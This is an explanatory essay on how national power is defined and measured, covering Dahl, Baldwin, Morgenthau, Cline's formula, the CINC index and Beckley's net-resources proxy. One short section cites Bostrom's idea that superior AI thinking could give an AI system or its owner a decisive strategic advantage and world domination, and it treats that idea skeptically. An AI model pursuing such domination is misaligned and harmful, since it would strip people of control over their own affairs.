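# Turning Resources into Results: National Power Frameworks and Artificial Intelligence

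## What power means, and why resources do not guarantee results

National power is the ability of a state to affect what other states, and the people in them, do. Writers have discussed it since Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power, and governments still work hard to measure it. They mostly count things such as people, territory, money, soldiers, ships and oil. Anything an actor holds that can help it influence others is a power resource, and people usually assume that actors with more of these resources will tend to get their way.

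Greater resources often fail to get a country what it wants. The United States was far richer and better armed than North Vietnam and still failed to achieve its aims there. Part of the difficulty lies in the word "power" itself. In *Power*, Daniel Drezner (2019) writes that scholars of international relations agree that power is the central concept of their field but disagree on what it means. They have attached many adjectives to it, including hard, soft, smart, sharp, structural and symbolic.

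### Dahl's definition

Most of the arguments start from a definition that the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* in 1957. Actor A has power over actor B insofar as A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Drezner calls this the most widely cited definition in political science, and says most scholars who cite it do so to criticise it.

Dahl's definition of power depends on the words "would not otherwise do". He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but anyone would think him mad to claim the credit, because they would have kept right anyway. He then imagines a policeman who stands at a junction where most cars go straight on and orders the drivers to turn. They turn, and we say that the policeman has power over them because his order changes what they do.

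Dahl turned this comparison into a quantity. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that his student Jones will read a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks politely and the chance stays at one in a hundred, he has no power over Jones in this matter, at least by asking. If he threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, he has a great deal. The amount of power, M, is the difference between two probabilities:

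M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act. For Jones and the threat, M is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. In another of Dahl's illustrations, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he does not, so M is 0.3. M is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do the thing. If a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably leads the boy to go swimming instead, the father has influence, but in the opposite direction from what he intended.

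Dahl's account applies to states as well as to Jones and his teacher, because he allowed governments and nation-states as actors. He also distinguished A's base of power, A's means of using it, and B's response. The base is everything A could exploit, such as a president's patronage and veto. The means are what A does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening the veto. Dahl called the base inert, meaning that it changes nobody's behaviour until somebody uses it. Comparing two actors' bases can therefore suggest which is more powerful, but settling the question requires comparing their effects on others' responses.

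### A stock or an outcome

The older view treats power as something a state has, much as it has territory. David Baldwin's survey *Power and International Relations* traces this view to the eighteenth century, when observers believed they could measure a state's power by its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. Kenneth Waltz, probably the most influential theorist of international politics in the later twentieth century, still ranked states by their combined score on size, resources, economy, military strength, stability and competence. More recently, John Mearsheimer has taken power to be the material assets available to a state. For Dahl and those who followed him, by contrast, power exists only between actors, so one actor's possessions are not enough to determine it.

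Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined the term soft power, also defined power by results, as the ability to influence others to get the outcome one wants. A 2009 essay in The American Interest adopts his definition and illustrates it with nuclear weapons, which are unmatched in destructive force but do little for their owners beyond deterring other nuclear states.

Each view is prone to its own mistake. Nicholas Kitchen's *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026) describes both, drawing on the philosopher Peter Morriss. The "vehicle fallacy" confuses power with the resources that produce it. The "exercise fallacy" confuses power with its successful use, as if an actor that failed once had never had any. Kitchen gives the example of a bottle of whiskey on a shelf. It can make someone drunk, but only if somebody drinks it, and the effect depends on the drinker and the company. He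 concludes that power is a probability of prevailing, which is close to what Dahl's subtraction implies.

### Scope and domain

An actor's probability of prevailing depends on whom it is trying to influence and about what. The technical terms are domain, for the people or states an actor can influence, and scope, for the matters on which it can influence them. Baldwin uses Guatemala to show why both are needed. Guatemala may be well placed in a border dispute with El Salvador and badly placed in trade talks with the United States. Its army, economy and population are the same in both cases, but the domain and scope differ. The question "How powerful is Guatemala?" therefore has no useful answer without a specified domain and scope.

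These terms have different meanings in different sources, which can confuse readers. Dahl used "domain" for an actor's base of power. Kitchen uses "domain" for the issue and "scope" for the range of actors, the reverse of Baldwin's usage.

Differences in scope and domain also make it hard to add up power. Dahl could get ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Asked which had more power, he replied that the question has no answer unless one treats students and parked cars as comparable. Anyone who ranks whole countries faces the same problem, and usually gets around it with an unstated assumption. Baldwin suspects that Waltz's unstated standard is the ability to win wars.

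### The paradox of unrealized power

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin called the failure of predictions based on resources "the paradox of unrealized power". His examples, all widely discussed at the time, were the American defeat in Vietnam, Arab governments' defiance of the United States, and the large influence of small allies such as Israel on American policy. He proposed two ways to explain them.

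One explanation for why resources fail to produce results is that the actor lacked the skill, will or unity to use them. This is a failure of power conversion, the process by which resources become influence. On this account, the Arabs had tanks but did not know how to use them, and the Americans had bombs but were unwilling to use them. Baldwin sums up the explanation as "He had the cards but played them poorly."

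The rival explanation is that the actor "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources were real but suited to a different contest. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for a rescue at short notice when North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968. On this account, the apparent paradox comes from the analyst's assumption that strength in one contest would carry over to another. A resource may even be a handicap in some contests. Baldwin remarks that a nuclear arsenal hinders a country that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

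Baldwin preferred the bridge-hand explanation because blaming the player can excuse any estimate of power, however bad. He imagines an analyst who counts two-headed goats and smog as power resources, sees the country that leads in both lose a world war, and concludes that its leaders lacked commitment. Blaming the player also draws attention away from the person being threatened or persuaded. If A threatens to beat B and B does not give in, an analyst of conversion will look for faults in how A made the threat and may overlook the possibility that B is a masochist.

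The two explanations call for different remedies. If the player was at fault, the actor needs better training, leadership, organisation and resolve, not more or different resources. If the hand was wrong for the game, better play will not help much, and the actor needs either other resources or aims that suit the ones it has. Baldwin therefore wants analysts to specify the contest before they count resources, just as one would ask whether an architect is planning a birdhouse or a cathedral before judging whether there are enough bricks. He also argues that preparing for the worst case is less prudent than it sounds. Money saved for a disaster will also cover a small misfortune, but a state that arms for domination may find it harder to persuade the people whose support it later needs.

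Baldwin's case against the bad-player explanation is weaker than it may look. He shows that analysts abuse the explanation, but not that skill seldom matters. He concedes that skill can matter when he says that a proper estimate of a state's capabilities should already include the probability of converting them successfully, and when he treats skill as another resource. As a rough test, if another actor with much the same resources did better against the same opponent on the same issue, poor skill was probably to blame. Such close comparisons are rare, which is one reason the debate continues.

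Whether a resource suits a task also depends partly on how much time an actor has. Drezner points out that in a crisis, an actor has to rely on resources that work immediately. Over decades, it can turn money into weapons or ideas into institutions.

### Why analysts count resources anyway

Michael Beckley, a political scientist who compares great powers by their resources, gives three reasons not to measure power by outcomes, even if power shows itself in them. Analysts learn outcomes only afterwards, too late to forecast them. Each outcome concerns a single issue. And judging by the result of the Vietnam War would make North Vietnam more powerful than the United States.

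Mearsheimer makes the first complaint, that Dahl's definition lets analysts assess power only after the event. Baldwin says this is wrong. An analyst can estimate beforehand what A could probably get B to do, as long as the estimate names B and the issue. This is hard, but Baldwin notes that even Mearsheimer calls working out the balance of power in advance only "almost impossible". Dahl's measure of power, M, is a difference between two probabilities, and people often estimate probabilities before the event.

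The two sides disagree less on the second point than they seem to. Baldwin also insists that outcomes are specific to particular issues, but he thinks the same is true of resources and that a general total hides this.

The Vietnam example is more awkward. Kitchen agrees that few people would describe the United States of the 1960s as less powerful than North Vietnam, whether in general or in that particular relationship. But calling North Vietnam more powerful sounds absurd partly because it leaves out the scope, and the narrower claim that North Vietnam had the better chance of deciding who would govern the South is defensible. Specifying the scope, however, yields a separate verdict for every dispute, and a government planning its budget for the next twenty years does not know which disputes it will have.

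Counting resources is therefore still a second-best way to estimate power, and a reasonable one for long-range questions. Even Baldwin grants that, other things being equal, a country with a large economy can probably influence more people on more issues than a country with a small one. Problems arise when analysts treat the count as a complete estimate.

### The steps from resources to outcomes

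Kitchen asks analysts to state a causal theory of power, that is, to say how the thing they measure is linked to a resource, and how the resource would produce an effect, under what conditions and at what cost. Take a state that wants to stop a stronger neighbour from seizing a border province. Between its assets and that result lie several steps:

1. It has to hold resources that matter, and the figures have to capture them. Military spending, for instance, can rise because of pensions or corruption and add nothing to the army.
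2. Something has to be left over after it has fed, governed and policed its own population.
3. What is left has to suit this contest, or be convertible into something that does. The technical term for such convertibility is fungibility.
4. Its organisations have to turn money, people and equipment into forces, or diplomacy, that work.
5. The neighbour has to respond as intended, and so do allies and onlookers. It may find a way round the defences, or care more about the province than anyone guessed.

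A good result at one step does not make up for failure at another. For illustration, if five steps each succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another, all five succeed together only about a third of the time. In reality, the steps affect one another. A rich state can hire better officers, and a frightened neighbour may give in before the army has to fight.

Baldwin would also object to leaving the opponent until last. Whether a threat is a resource depends on what the other side fears and values, so he would include the fifth step in the initial count of resources.

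### The question about AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that superior thinking would give an AI system, or a state or company that commands one, control over the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other respects large enough to allow complete world domination, and he lists skills that might produce one, such as strategy, hacking and persuasion. Unlike troops or oil, better thinking might raise the odds at all five steps, by helping its owner earn money, choose contests that suit it, run organisations and anticipate opponents. But the argument still depends on every step working. A plan needs factories, people or machines to carry it out, and rivals who know they are being out-thought may refuse to take part.

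## National power inventories and the elements that multiply the rest

Turning resources into results starts with deciding what to count. Hans Morgenthau, a German-born political scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote one of the most influential lists in his textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948). Later editions name nine elements of national power: geography, natural resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, national morale, the quality of diplomacy and the quality of government. In *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) consider Morgenthau perhaps the most systematic modern theorist on this question and note that many others followed him.

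### Morgenthau's nine elements

Analysts can count much of what falls under geography, natural resources, industry, the military and population, such as a country's area, its oil and steel output, and its numbers of soldiers and inhabitants. They cannot count character, morale, diplomacy or government in this way. A chapter from E-IR, an online publisher in international relations, likewise divides the nine elements into material and non-material sources of power. The division is not exact, because Morgenthau's military preparedness included leadership and the quality of the troops as well as their number.

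Morgenthau defined national morale as how firmly a people supports its government's foreign policy, in peace or in war. He used national character to mean lasting traits of mind, such as the thoroughness he saw in Germans, which few scholars would now try to measure. He thought good government kept a country's aims in proportion to its means and won public support for those aims.

Morgenthau thought diplomacy the most important element of national power, though an unstable one, because it brings the others to bear. A country may have harbours, coal, army divisions and a loyal public, but in peacetime it needs diplomats to choose its aims, win allies and decide when to press a demand, as it needs generals in war. He compared diplomacy to the brain of national power and morale to its soul. Between the world wars, he argued, the United States had the resources of a great power but a foreign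 policy that left most of them idle. He credited France's recovery of its standing between 1890 and 1914 largely to skilful diplomacy.

If diplomacy makes the other elements usable, an analyst cannot simply add it to them to get a total. Morgenthau warned against treating any single factor as overriding, but he gave no weights and no rule for combining the nine elements. Similarly, Klaus Knorr's *The War Potential of Nations* (1956) lists economic capacity, administrative competence and motivation for war but, as Tellis and colleagues point out, offers no model of how they fit together.

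### Cline's formula

Ray Cline (1975), in *World power assessment*, proposed such a rule. Cline had held senior posts in the CIA, including chief of station in Taiwan, before he moved to a research centre at Georgetown University. Höhn (2011), in *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, compares 69 power formulas and considers Cline's the best known of them internationally. It is:

Pp = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

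Pp is perceived power. The other letters stand for:

- C, critical mass: population and territory.
- E, economic capability: national output, plus energy, minerals, industry, food and trade.
- M, military capability: nuclear and conventional forces.
- S, strategic purpose: how well a government sets goals that protect and advance its interests abroad.
- W, national will: how much resolve it can mobilise among its citizens behind its defence and foreign policy.

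The first bracket holds gross totals, with nothing deducted for the cost of feeding and policing the population. The second bracket is a multiplier, which scales the value of other resources instead of adding to them. Strategy and will thus have roughly the role in Cline's book that Morgenthau gave to diplomacy. Cline regarded the multiplication sign as the most meaningful part of the formula.

Cline changed the points from one edition to the next. In 1977, by Höhn's tabulation, the maximum scores were:

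| Element | What earned the points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Critical mass | Population 50, territory 50, strategic location 5 | 105 |
| Economic capability | National output 100; energy, minerals, industry, food grains and trade 20 each | 200 |
| Military capability | Nuclear forces 100, conventional forces 100, bonus for effort 10 | 210 |
| Strategic purpose | Cline's judgement | 1.0 |
| National will | Cline's judgement | 1.0 |

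A perfect state would therefore score 515 × 2, or 1,030.

Most of the material scores came from published figures, which Cline sometimes sorted into bands. *The Sino-American dispute for world hegemony* (Fayal and Freire, 2025) sets out some of his rules. A country with more than 200 million people got 50 points for population, one with 100 to 200 million got 25, and one with 50 to 100 million got 13. A country of 201 million would therefore get twice the points of one of 199 million. For national output, the largest economy got 100 points and the rest got points in proportion. Cline also made exceptions. In his figures for 1978, he took 25 points off China's population score because its income per head was below $500.

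He had no comparable data for strategy and will. For will, he chose a number after considering how culturally integrated a nation was, how strong its leadership was, and how well its strategy served the national interest. For 1978 he gave the United States 0.4 out of 1 for will, and China 0.2.

### What the multiplication assumes

Suppose a large state has 100 points of people, wealth and arms, and a multiplier of 1.0. A smaller state has 60 points, but also a clearer strategy and a more determined public, which give it a multiplier of 1.7. The large state scores 100 × 1.0 = 100, and the smaller one scores 60 × 1.7 = 102 despite having only three-fifths of the resources.

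The smaller state's lead is fragile. The two states tie when its multiplier is about 1.67, so an analyst who had put it at 1.6 would have ranked the larger state first, and nobody can judge a nation's determination that precisely.

If both states improve their strategy enough to raise their multipliers by 0.1, the large state gains 10 points and the smaller one gains 6, because the large state has more resources to multiply. Adding 10 points of resources to each state instead raises the large state's score by 10 and the smaller one's by 17, because the smaller state makes better use of them. A third state with only 2 points of resources would score 4 even with the highest possible multiplier, 2.0.

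The geographer Clifford German had already calculated national power scores in 1960. His formula added up land, population, industry and military size, then doubled the total for any country with nuclear weapons. In the results that Höhn reprints, the doubling added 3,242.5 points to the United States' score but only 631.5 to Britain's, because the United States had a higher total to begin with. It still lifted Britain above China and West Germany, which both had more points before the doubling.

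An additive formula would rank the states differently. Suppose each full unit of strategy and will were worth 50 points, added to a state's resources. The large state would score 100 + 50 = 150, the smaller one 60 + 85 = 145, and the tiny one 2 + 100 = 102. The large state leads again, and the tiny state now scores about two-thirds as much. An extra 0.1 of will adds 5 points to any state's score, regardless of its resources.

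The power index that The American Interest proposed in 2009 adds weighted scores for military strength (40%), economic strength (25%), governance (20%) and social capital (15%), which is roughly the health, education and mutual trust of citizens. The essay limits governance and social capital to a combined 35% because a country, such as Bhutan, can be happy and well run and still have little power. Even so, a perfectly governed and trusting state with no army and no economy would score 35 out of 100, while a badly governed state with half marks for both its army and its economy, and none for anything else, would score 32.5. Using governance and social capital as multipliers would avoid this result without limiting their weight.

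Cline's formula is only partly multiplicative, because he added the items within each bracket. Points for grain can therefore make up for missing points for tanks, and strategy can make up for a lack of will. Höhn observes that a country with zero in the second bracket has zero power, but this happens only when strategy and will are both zero. A country whose public is ready to fight for a government with no plan still gets a positive score. If strategy and will are each necessary, an analyst should multiply them instead of adding them.

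The result of such a formula depends on which terms will multiplies. A year before Cline, the British counterinsurgency expert Robert Thompson published a formula that he described as the Russian understanding of power: manpower + applied resources × will. As written, will multiplies only the applied resources, so a country with no will still has the power of its manpower. Richard Nixon endorsed the formula in a 1980 book, but he took will to multiply everything and concluded that if will is zero, the whole equation is zero.

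Others kept the structure of Cline's formula but changed its terms. The Brazilian general Carlos de Meira Mattos added a third term, power of persuasion, to the second bracket, because he thought the United States had isolated itself in Vietnam by failing to convince its traditional allies to take part. Persuasion is close to what Morgenthau called diplomacy, which had no separate term in Cline's formula.

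### What Cline's scores showed

The formula's most striking result was that the Soviet Union was about twice as powerful as the United States. It comes from the 1975 edition. The lead was much smaller in 1977 and had grown again by 1980, as the totals that Höhn collected show:

| Edition | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet score as a multiple of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 67.5 | 35.0 | 1.9 |
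| 1977 | 523 | 421 | 1.2 |
| 1980 | 458 | 304 | 1.5 |

Much of the 1975 gap must come from the second bracket. The material items were worth at most 50 points, so the Soviet Union needed a multiplier of at least 1.35 to reach 67.5. If the United States scored close to 50 on those items, as its economy and arsenal would suggest, its multiplier was about 0.7. Höhn's explanation is that Cline saw the Vietnam War as a humiliating defeat caused by misguided strategy and lack of resolve, and that he calculated the numbers to promote his policy recommendations.

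Other scores are hard to accept under any interpretation. In 1980 Taiwan had 49 points and South Korea 46, while India had 36. Höhn cites the Taiwanese scholar Chang Chin-Lung, who thought Cline had rewarded committed anti-communist allies. Iran had 128 points in 1977, more than France, China or Britain, but only 16 in the 1980 edition, which followed the Iranian revolution. Many countries' scores fell between those editions, but by far less than eightfold, and Iran still had most of its land, people and oil.

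Cline acknowledged that his measures reflected his own arbitrary judgements about particular years, and wrote that governments act on perceptions of power, which are volatile. A formula for perceived power ought to be subjective, but Cline used his own perceptions and did not survey the governments whose behaviour he had in mind. Thomas Saaty and Mohamad Khouja did carry out a survey for a 1976 article, asking people they described only as "experienced" to compare countries in pairs. The United States came out with about two and a half times the influence of the Soviet Union. Their index had no term for will or strategy, so their result is not strictly comparable with Cline's, but the difference shows how far apart two measures of perception could be for almost the same years.

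Fayal and Freire, who work at Brazil's war college, applied Cline's formula to today's United States and China. On material items, the United States scored 392 points and China 342, or 87% of the American total. After the multipliers, 1.35 for the United States and 1.01 for China, the scores were 530 and 346, which put China at 65%. Fayal and Freire took the will component of both multipliers unchanged from Cline's 1978 figures. For China, they reasoned that the state had not given the public a larger part in national affairs since then.

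The ranking depends on that choice. If China's score for will were raised from 0.2 to about 0.74 and nothing else changed, the two countries would tie. Fayal and Freire also projected the scores to 2075, using forecasts that give China the larger economy and assuming it has the stronger military. China still came second, by 404 to 503. They attribute this to its authoritarian model, but they had fixed the multipliers in advance, and with those multipliers China could not have come first even with the maximum score on every material item.

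### Reading will from the result

A more basic objection is that analysts infer will and strategy from the outcomes these qualities are supposed to explain. They might conclude from America's loss in Vietnam that its will was weak, then explain the loss by saying that weak will reduced its power below what its resources suggested. Analysts who can choose any multiplier between 0 and 2 can make the formula fit any war once it is over. For example, giving a country 2.0 and its opponent 0.2 makes them equal when the opponent has ten times the resources.

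This reasoning is a version of what Kitchen calls the exercise fallacy, which confuses power with its successful use. It also resembles the bad-player explanation that Baldwin distrusted, but adds a numerical score. Baldwin made the related criticism that Cline's formula ignores the situation. A public that was tired of fighting in Vietnam may have been ready to defend California, but the formula uses one score for national will in both cases.

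In 1972, Steven Rosen tried to measure will. He defined a country's strength as its capabilities multiplied by its tolerance of costs, and one of his measures of tolerance was the number of soldiers killed relative to population. By his figures, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong had lost around 800,000 men from a population of just over 20 million, or nearly 4%. The United States had lost fewer than 50,000 from more than 200 million, or about 0.025%. The first rate is roughly 160 times the second, a difference large enough to offset an enormous gap in wealth.

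Rosen's method removes the analyst's arbitrary judgment, but it is still circular because it uses deaths from the war it is meant to explain. Deaths also depend on the enemy's firepower. The United States lost fewer soldiers partly because its opponents had fewer means of killing them, so its losses do not show how many deaths Americans would have tolerated. The figures would be more persuasive if they predicted who would hold out longer in a later war.

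### Why leaving them out is also an error

Most power indexes avoid these difficulties by counting only material items. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), for example, is a state's average share of the world total on six material measures. Tellis and colleagues attribute this reliance on material items largely to the difficulty of measuring the qualities of groups and leaders uniformly. But omitting will and strategy is also a judgement, because in Cline's terms it gives every country the same multiplier, which is usually wrong.

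In 1974, Richard Rosecrance and three colleagues compared five European powers from 1870 to 1881 on 25 variables, including warships, steel, railways and school enrolment. They considered combining military strength with zeal but kept to what they called objective qualities. Their index ranked France first and Germany third in 1870, the year the two went to war and Germany crushed France. The diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder, reviewing the work, compared the method to a drunk looking for his lost coin under the street lamp because the light is better there. Leaving out zeal may not explain the whole error, because the index had other faults, such as ranking countries without recording the size of the gaps between them.

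The same caution applies to later wars. The American Interest essay cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with the larger army and population won 71% of the time. Size therefore predicted the winner much better than chance, but failed to do so in more than a quarter of the wars. At a workshop that RAND, the American research organisation, held with CIA analysts, participants observed that smaller armies had beaten larger ones through better training, doctrine and strategy. They also thought that a sense of unity and purpose probably belonged in an ideal measure of power, though none of them could say how to build such a measure. Tellis and colleagues had already broken some of these factors down into things an analyst can inspect in their 2000 report, which the workshop discussed. They grouped them under conversion capability, the means by which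 armed forces turn resources into fighting ability.

Tellis and colleagues argue for including qualitative factors by citing the Soviet Union and Iraq, which both ranked as relatively significant powers on some aggregate indicators. The Soviet Union then collapsed from within in 1991, and Iraq proved ineffectual in war. But Cline did include qualitative factors, and they made his estimate worse, because his multipliers raised the Soviet Union's score and lowered that of the United States. Including will and strategy improves an estimate only if the analyst's judgement of them contains some information. If that judgement is mostly opinion, a multiplier applies its error to every other item in the formula.

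Schroeder suggested finding out how knowledgeable people at the time had judged and weighted the elements of power. This would help with circularity, because people who wrote before a war could not have based their judgments on its result, though they could still be wrong. An analyst can also give the multiplier as a range. If the smaller state in the invented example has a multiplier between 1.4 and 1.8, its score lies between 84 and 108, so an analyst cannot tell whether it is stronger than the state with 100.

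## Composite indices, and gross against net resources

Analysts who distrust guesses about will and strategy can leave them out and try to count material resources better. Scholars of war most often use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) for this. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first version in 1972, for major powers only. The Correlates of War Project, an academic group that collects data on states and their wars, has since extended it to all states and to every year from 1816 to 2022.

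### How CINC works

CINC combines six measures: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the calculation in three steps:

1. For each measure, add up the figures for all states in a given year.
2. Divide each state's figure by that total to get its share.
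3. Average the state's six shares, giving each the same weight.

A state with 300,000 of the world's 20 million soldiers would have a 0.015 share of military personnel. If another state's six shares are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, they add up to 0.186 and average 0.031, so that state has about 3% of the world's capabilities.

When a figure is missing, the Project averages the remaining shares. If the figure for the example state's largest share were missing, its score would be 0.022, the mean of the other five, and it would look almost a third weaker. About one entry in six lacks at least one of the six figures.

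Because every score is a share, a state can also fall in the index without losing anything. India's independence in 1947 added its people to the world total and so lowered the population share of every existing state.

The Correlates of War Project wanted figures that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as they do now, which ruled out most modern technology. It left out geography because the value of an island or a long border depends on which neighbour is considered. It also left out the quality of government and of security officials, reasoning that these affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities and are not capabilities themselves. Cline had tried to capture something similar with his multiplier. The Project adds that it never meant CINC to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crises or war, but many scholars have used it as a stand-in for the chance of winning.

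### Rankings that look wrong

CINC has put China ahead of the United States since the mid-1990s, when China's economy was about a tenth the size of the American one at market exchange rates. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, discusses the political scientist Phil Arena's objection that few observers would endorse this ranking. He thinks CINC gives too much weight to raw materials and does not adjust for the quality of armed forces. CINC also places Brazil above Britain and France and ranks Israel and Singapore among the weaker states of their regions.

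Steel explains part of China's lead. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which gives it a score of about 0.09 before counting its people or army. A person can count three times, once in total population, again if they live in a large city, and again if they join the army. Energy use counts as strength even when old factories waste it, so a country that learned to make the same goods with half the coal would lose points.

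The rules for counting soldiers also produce odd results. The Project counts regular troops on 1 January each year, so it misses an army that a state raises in March and disbands in November. It also leaves out American reservists, and irregular forces even where a country has no others, as it did for Costa Rica and Switzerland.

A single error can substantially change a score that has only six parts. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* records that an earlier version gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting that entry, one of about 72,000, cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

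A strange ranking does not by itself prove that an index is wrong. Kitchen observes that people tend to verify power indices by a "smell test", accepting an index if its results look about right. This test works only for people who already know which states are strong, and they hardly need the index. Anyone else cannot tell whether a surprising ranking is an error or a correct result.

### Beckley's deductions

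Michael Beckley proposed an explanation for the odd rankings and a way to test it. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that indicators such as population and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, measure gross resources. They show the total a country commands. What it can use against other countries is its net resources, which remain after it has met the costs of producing its wealth and looking after its own people. He draws up a balance sheet with three deductions:

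- Production costs are what a country uses up or spoils in creating wealth. GDP already leaves out the materials that firms buy from one another, but it does not subtract worn-out machines, polluted rivers or the money a state spends keeping loss-making companies alive. AI work has production costs too, such as computing and human checking.
- Welfare costs are what it takes to feed, house, teach and care for the population.
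- Security costs are what it takes to police the country and protect it from its neighbours.

A larger population therefore gives a country more workers and recruits, but also more people to feed and police. GDP hides this burden because spending on food, clinics and prison guards raises GDP. CINC hides it more thoroughly because it counts people regardless of what they produce.

Nobody has a full balance sheet for every country since 1816, so Beckley uses a stand-in that goes back to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. He multiplies GDP by GDP per head. GDP represents the size of a country's resources, and GDP per head represents how efficiently it produces and uses them. If Y is GDP and N is population, then:

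Proxy = Y × (Y ÷ N) = Y² ÷ N

Take two invented countries, in whatever units one likes:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 10 | 5 |
| Population | 1,000 | 50 |
| GDP per head | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A leads by 2 to 1 on gross resources, and B leads by 5 to 1 on the proxy for net resources.

Beckley's theory subtracts costs, but the proxy multiplies instead, so their results can differ. Suppose it costs 0.008 a head to keep people alive and in order. A then has 10 − 8 = 2 left over and B has 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, so B leads by a little more than 2 to 1. If the cost is only 0.004 a head, A has 6 left and B has 4.8, so A leads. The proxy gives B a lead of 5 to 1 in both cases because it doesn't include these costs.

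The difference matters most for China. *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, H-Diplo/ISSF's set of reviews of Beckley's 2018 book, recalls that the International Monetary Fund announced in 2014 that China's GDP had passed America's at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. When two countries have equal GDPs, the one with fewer people scores higher on the proxy, by the ratio of their populations. China had a little over four times as many people as the United States, so the United States led by more than 4 to 1, and China would have needed about twice America's GDP to draw level. Beckley concluded that the American lead was much larger than people usually assume and that the United States would remain the only superpower for many decades.

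### Did the net measure predict better?

Beckley tested the measures by checking how often the side with more resources won past conflicts. One test covered 54 wars between 1816 and 2010 with a single state on each side, and another covered 276 disputes. The numbers of correct predictions in the table were calculated from his percentages.

| Measure | 54 bilateral wars | 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
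| GDP | 68% (about 37) | 64% (about 177) |
| CINC | 70% (about 38) | 64% (about 177) |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% (about 42) | 70% (about 193) |

The proxy correctly predicts the winners of four more wars than CINC and five more than GDP. Two measures can be compared only on the wars where they predict different winners, and if neither were better, each would have an even chance of being right in any of those wars. In the best case for the proxy, it and CINC disagreed on only four wars, and the proxy was right in all four. That would happen by chance one time in 16. If the proxy also missed some wars that CINC got right, luck becomes a more likely explanation.

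The war sample also excludes the largest wars. It leaves out both world wars because several states fought on each side, and the Vietnam War because South Vietnam, South Korea and Australia fought alongside the United States. Picking the larger side as the winner does about as well as CINC, and was right in 71% of Arreguín-Toft's 196 wars.

In the larger sample of disputes, the proxy makes about 16 more correct picks than its rivals, a lead that is harder to attribute to luck. But disputes are not a random sample of disagreements, because a weak state that expects to lose will often give way before anyone mobilises, and its case never enters the data. The recorded disputes probably include an unusual number in which the weaker side had some reason for hope, such as an ally, difficult terrain or a greater stake in the result. The figures may therefore understate how often the side with more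 resources prevails in general, and nobody knows whether the proxy would keep its lead in disagreements that never became disputes.

Beckley also reran 24 published statistical studies, replacing their measures of power with his proxy. The proxy fitted the data better than CINC in 17 studies, but better than GDP in only 11. If the studies were independent and the two measures equally good, the proxy would beat CINC in 17 or more only about 3% of the time, but studies that draw on the same historical data are not fully independent. The replications give a good reason to stop using CINC but almost no reason to prefer net resources to GDP, which is itself a gross measure.

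Beckley objects elsewhere to measuring power by outcomes, but here he uses outcomes to judge his measure. These positions are compatible because a single lost war is weak evidence about a country's power, while a measure that predicts winners no better than chance over many wars is of little use for forecasting.

### The Soviet Union and the United States

Beckley backed up the statistics with histories of long rivalries in which measures of gross and net resources gave different results, including the Cold War. In CINC, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the early 1970s and stayed ahead for most of the next two decades. It had more people, about twice as many soldiers and, by then, a larger steel industry. As The American Interest points out, scholars who measured power exaggerated Soviet strength for more than forty years.

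The three deductions help to explain the error. Soviet factories used more energy and materials than American ones to make the same goods, and CINC counted much of this waste as strength. About a fifth of Soviet workers were in farming, compared with 3 or 4% of American workers, yet the Soviet Union still had to import grain. Soviet leaders also paid for garrisons in Eastern Europe, a large internal security apparatus and, after their quarrel with China in the 1960s, an army along the Chinese border. The United States needed less to defend its own territory because it had weak neighbours and an ocean on either side.

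The Cold War counts against CINC but not against GDP. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Soviet output in 1973 at about 43% of American output, and Soviet output per head at about 36%. GDP therefore put the United States ahead by more than 2 to 1. The proxy multiplies the two percentages, which makes the Soviet total about 15% of the American one and widens the lead to more than 6 to 1. GDP and the proxy both put the eventual winner ahead, so the outcome cannot show which is better.

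A lead of 6 to 1 also makes it hard to explain how the Soviet Union kept up for so long. Part of the answer is that its government took a larger share of what its people produced. Western estimates put Soviet military spending at roughly 12 to 15% of output in the mid-1970s, against 5 or 6% for the United States. Since the Soviet economy was 43% as large, the two military budgets were about the same size. A government that is willing to keep its people poor can match a much richer rival in one field for decades. The proxy misses this because it treats low income per head as a sign that the state has little to use, but the Soviet state took a large share anyway.

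Resources do not account for the whole result either. The United States had rich allies in Western Europe and Japan, whose resources neither CINC nor the proxy adds to the American total. The Soviet Union broke up partly because of nationalist movements in its republics and Mikhail Gorbachev's political reforms. Economic weakness made those reforms more urgent but did not determine their form.

### Problems with the proxy

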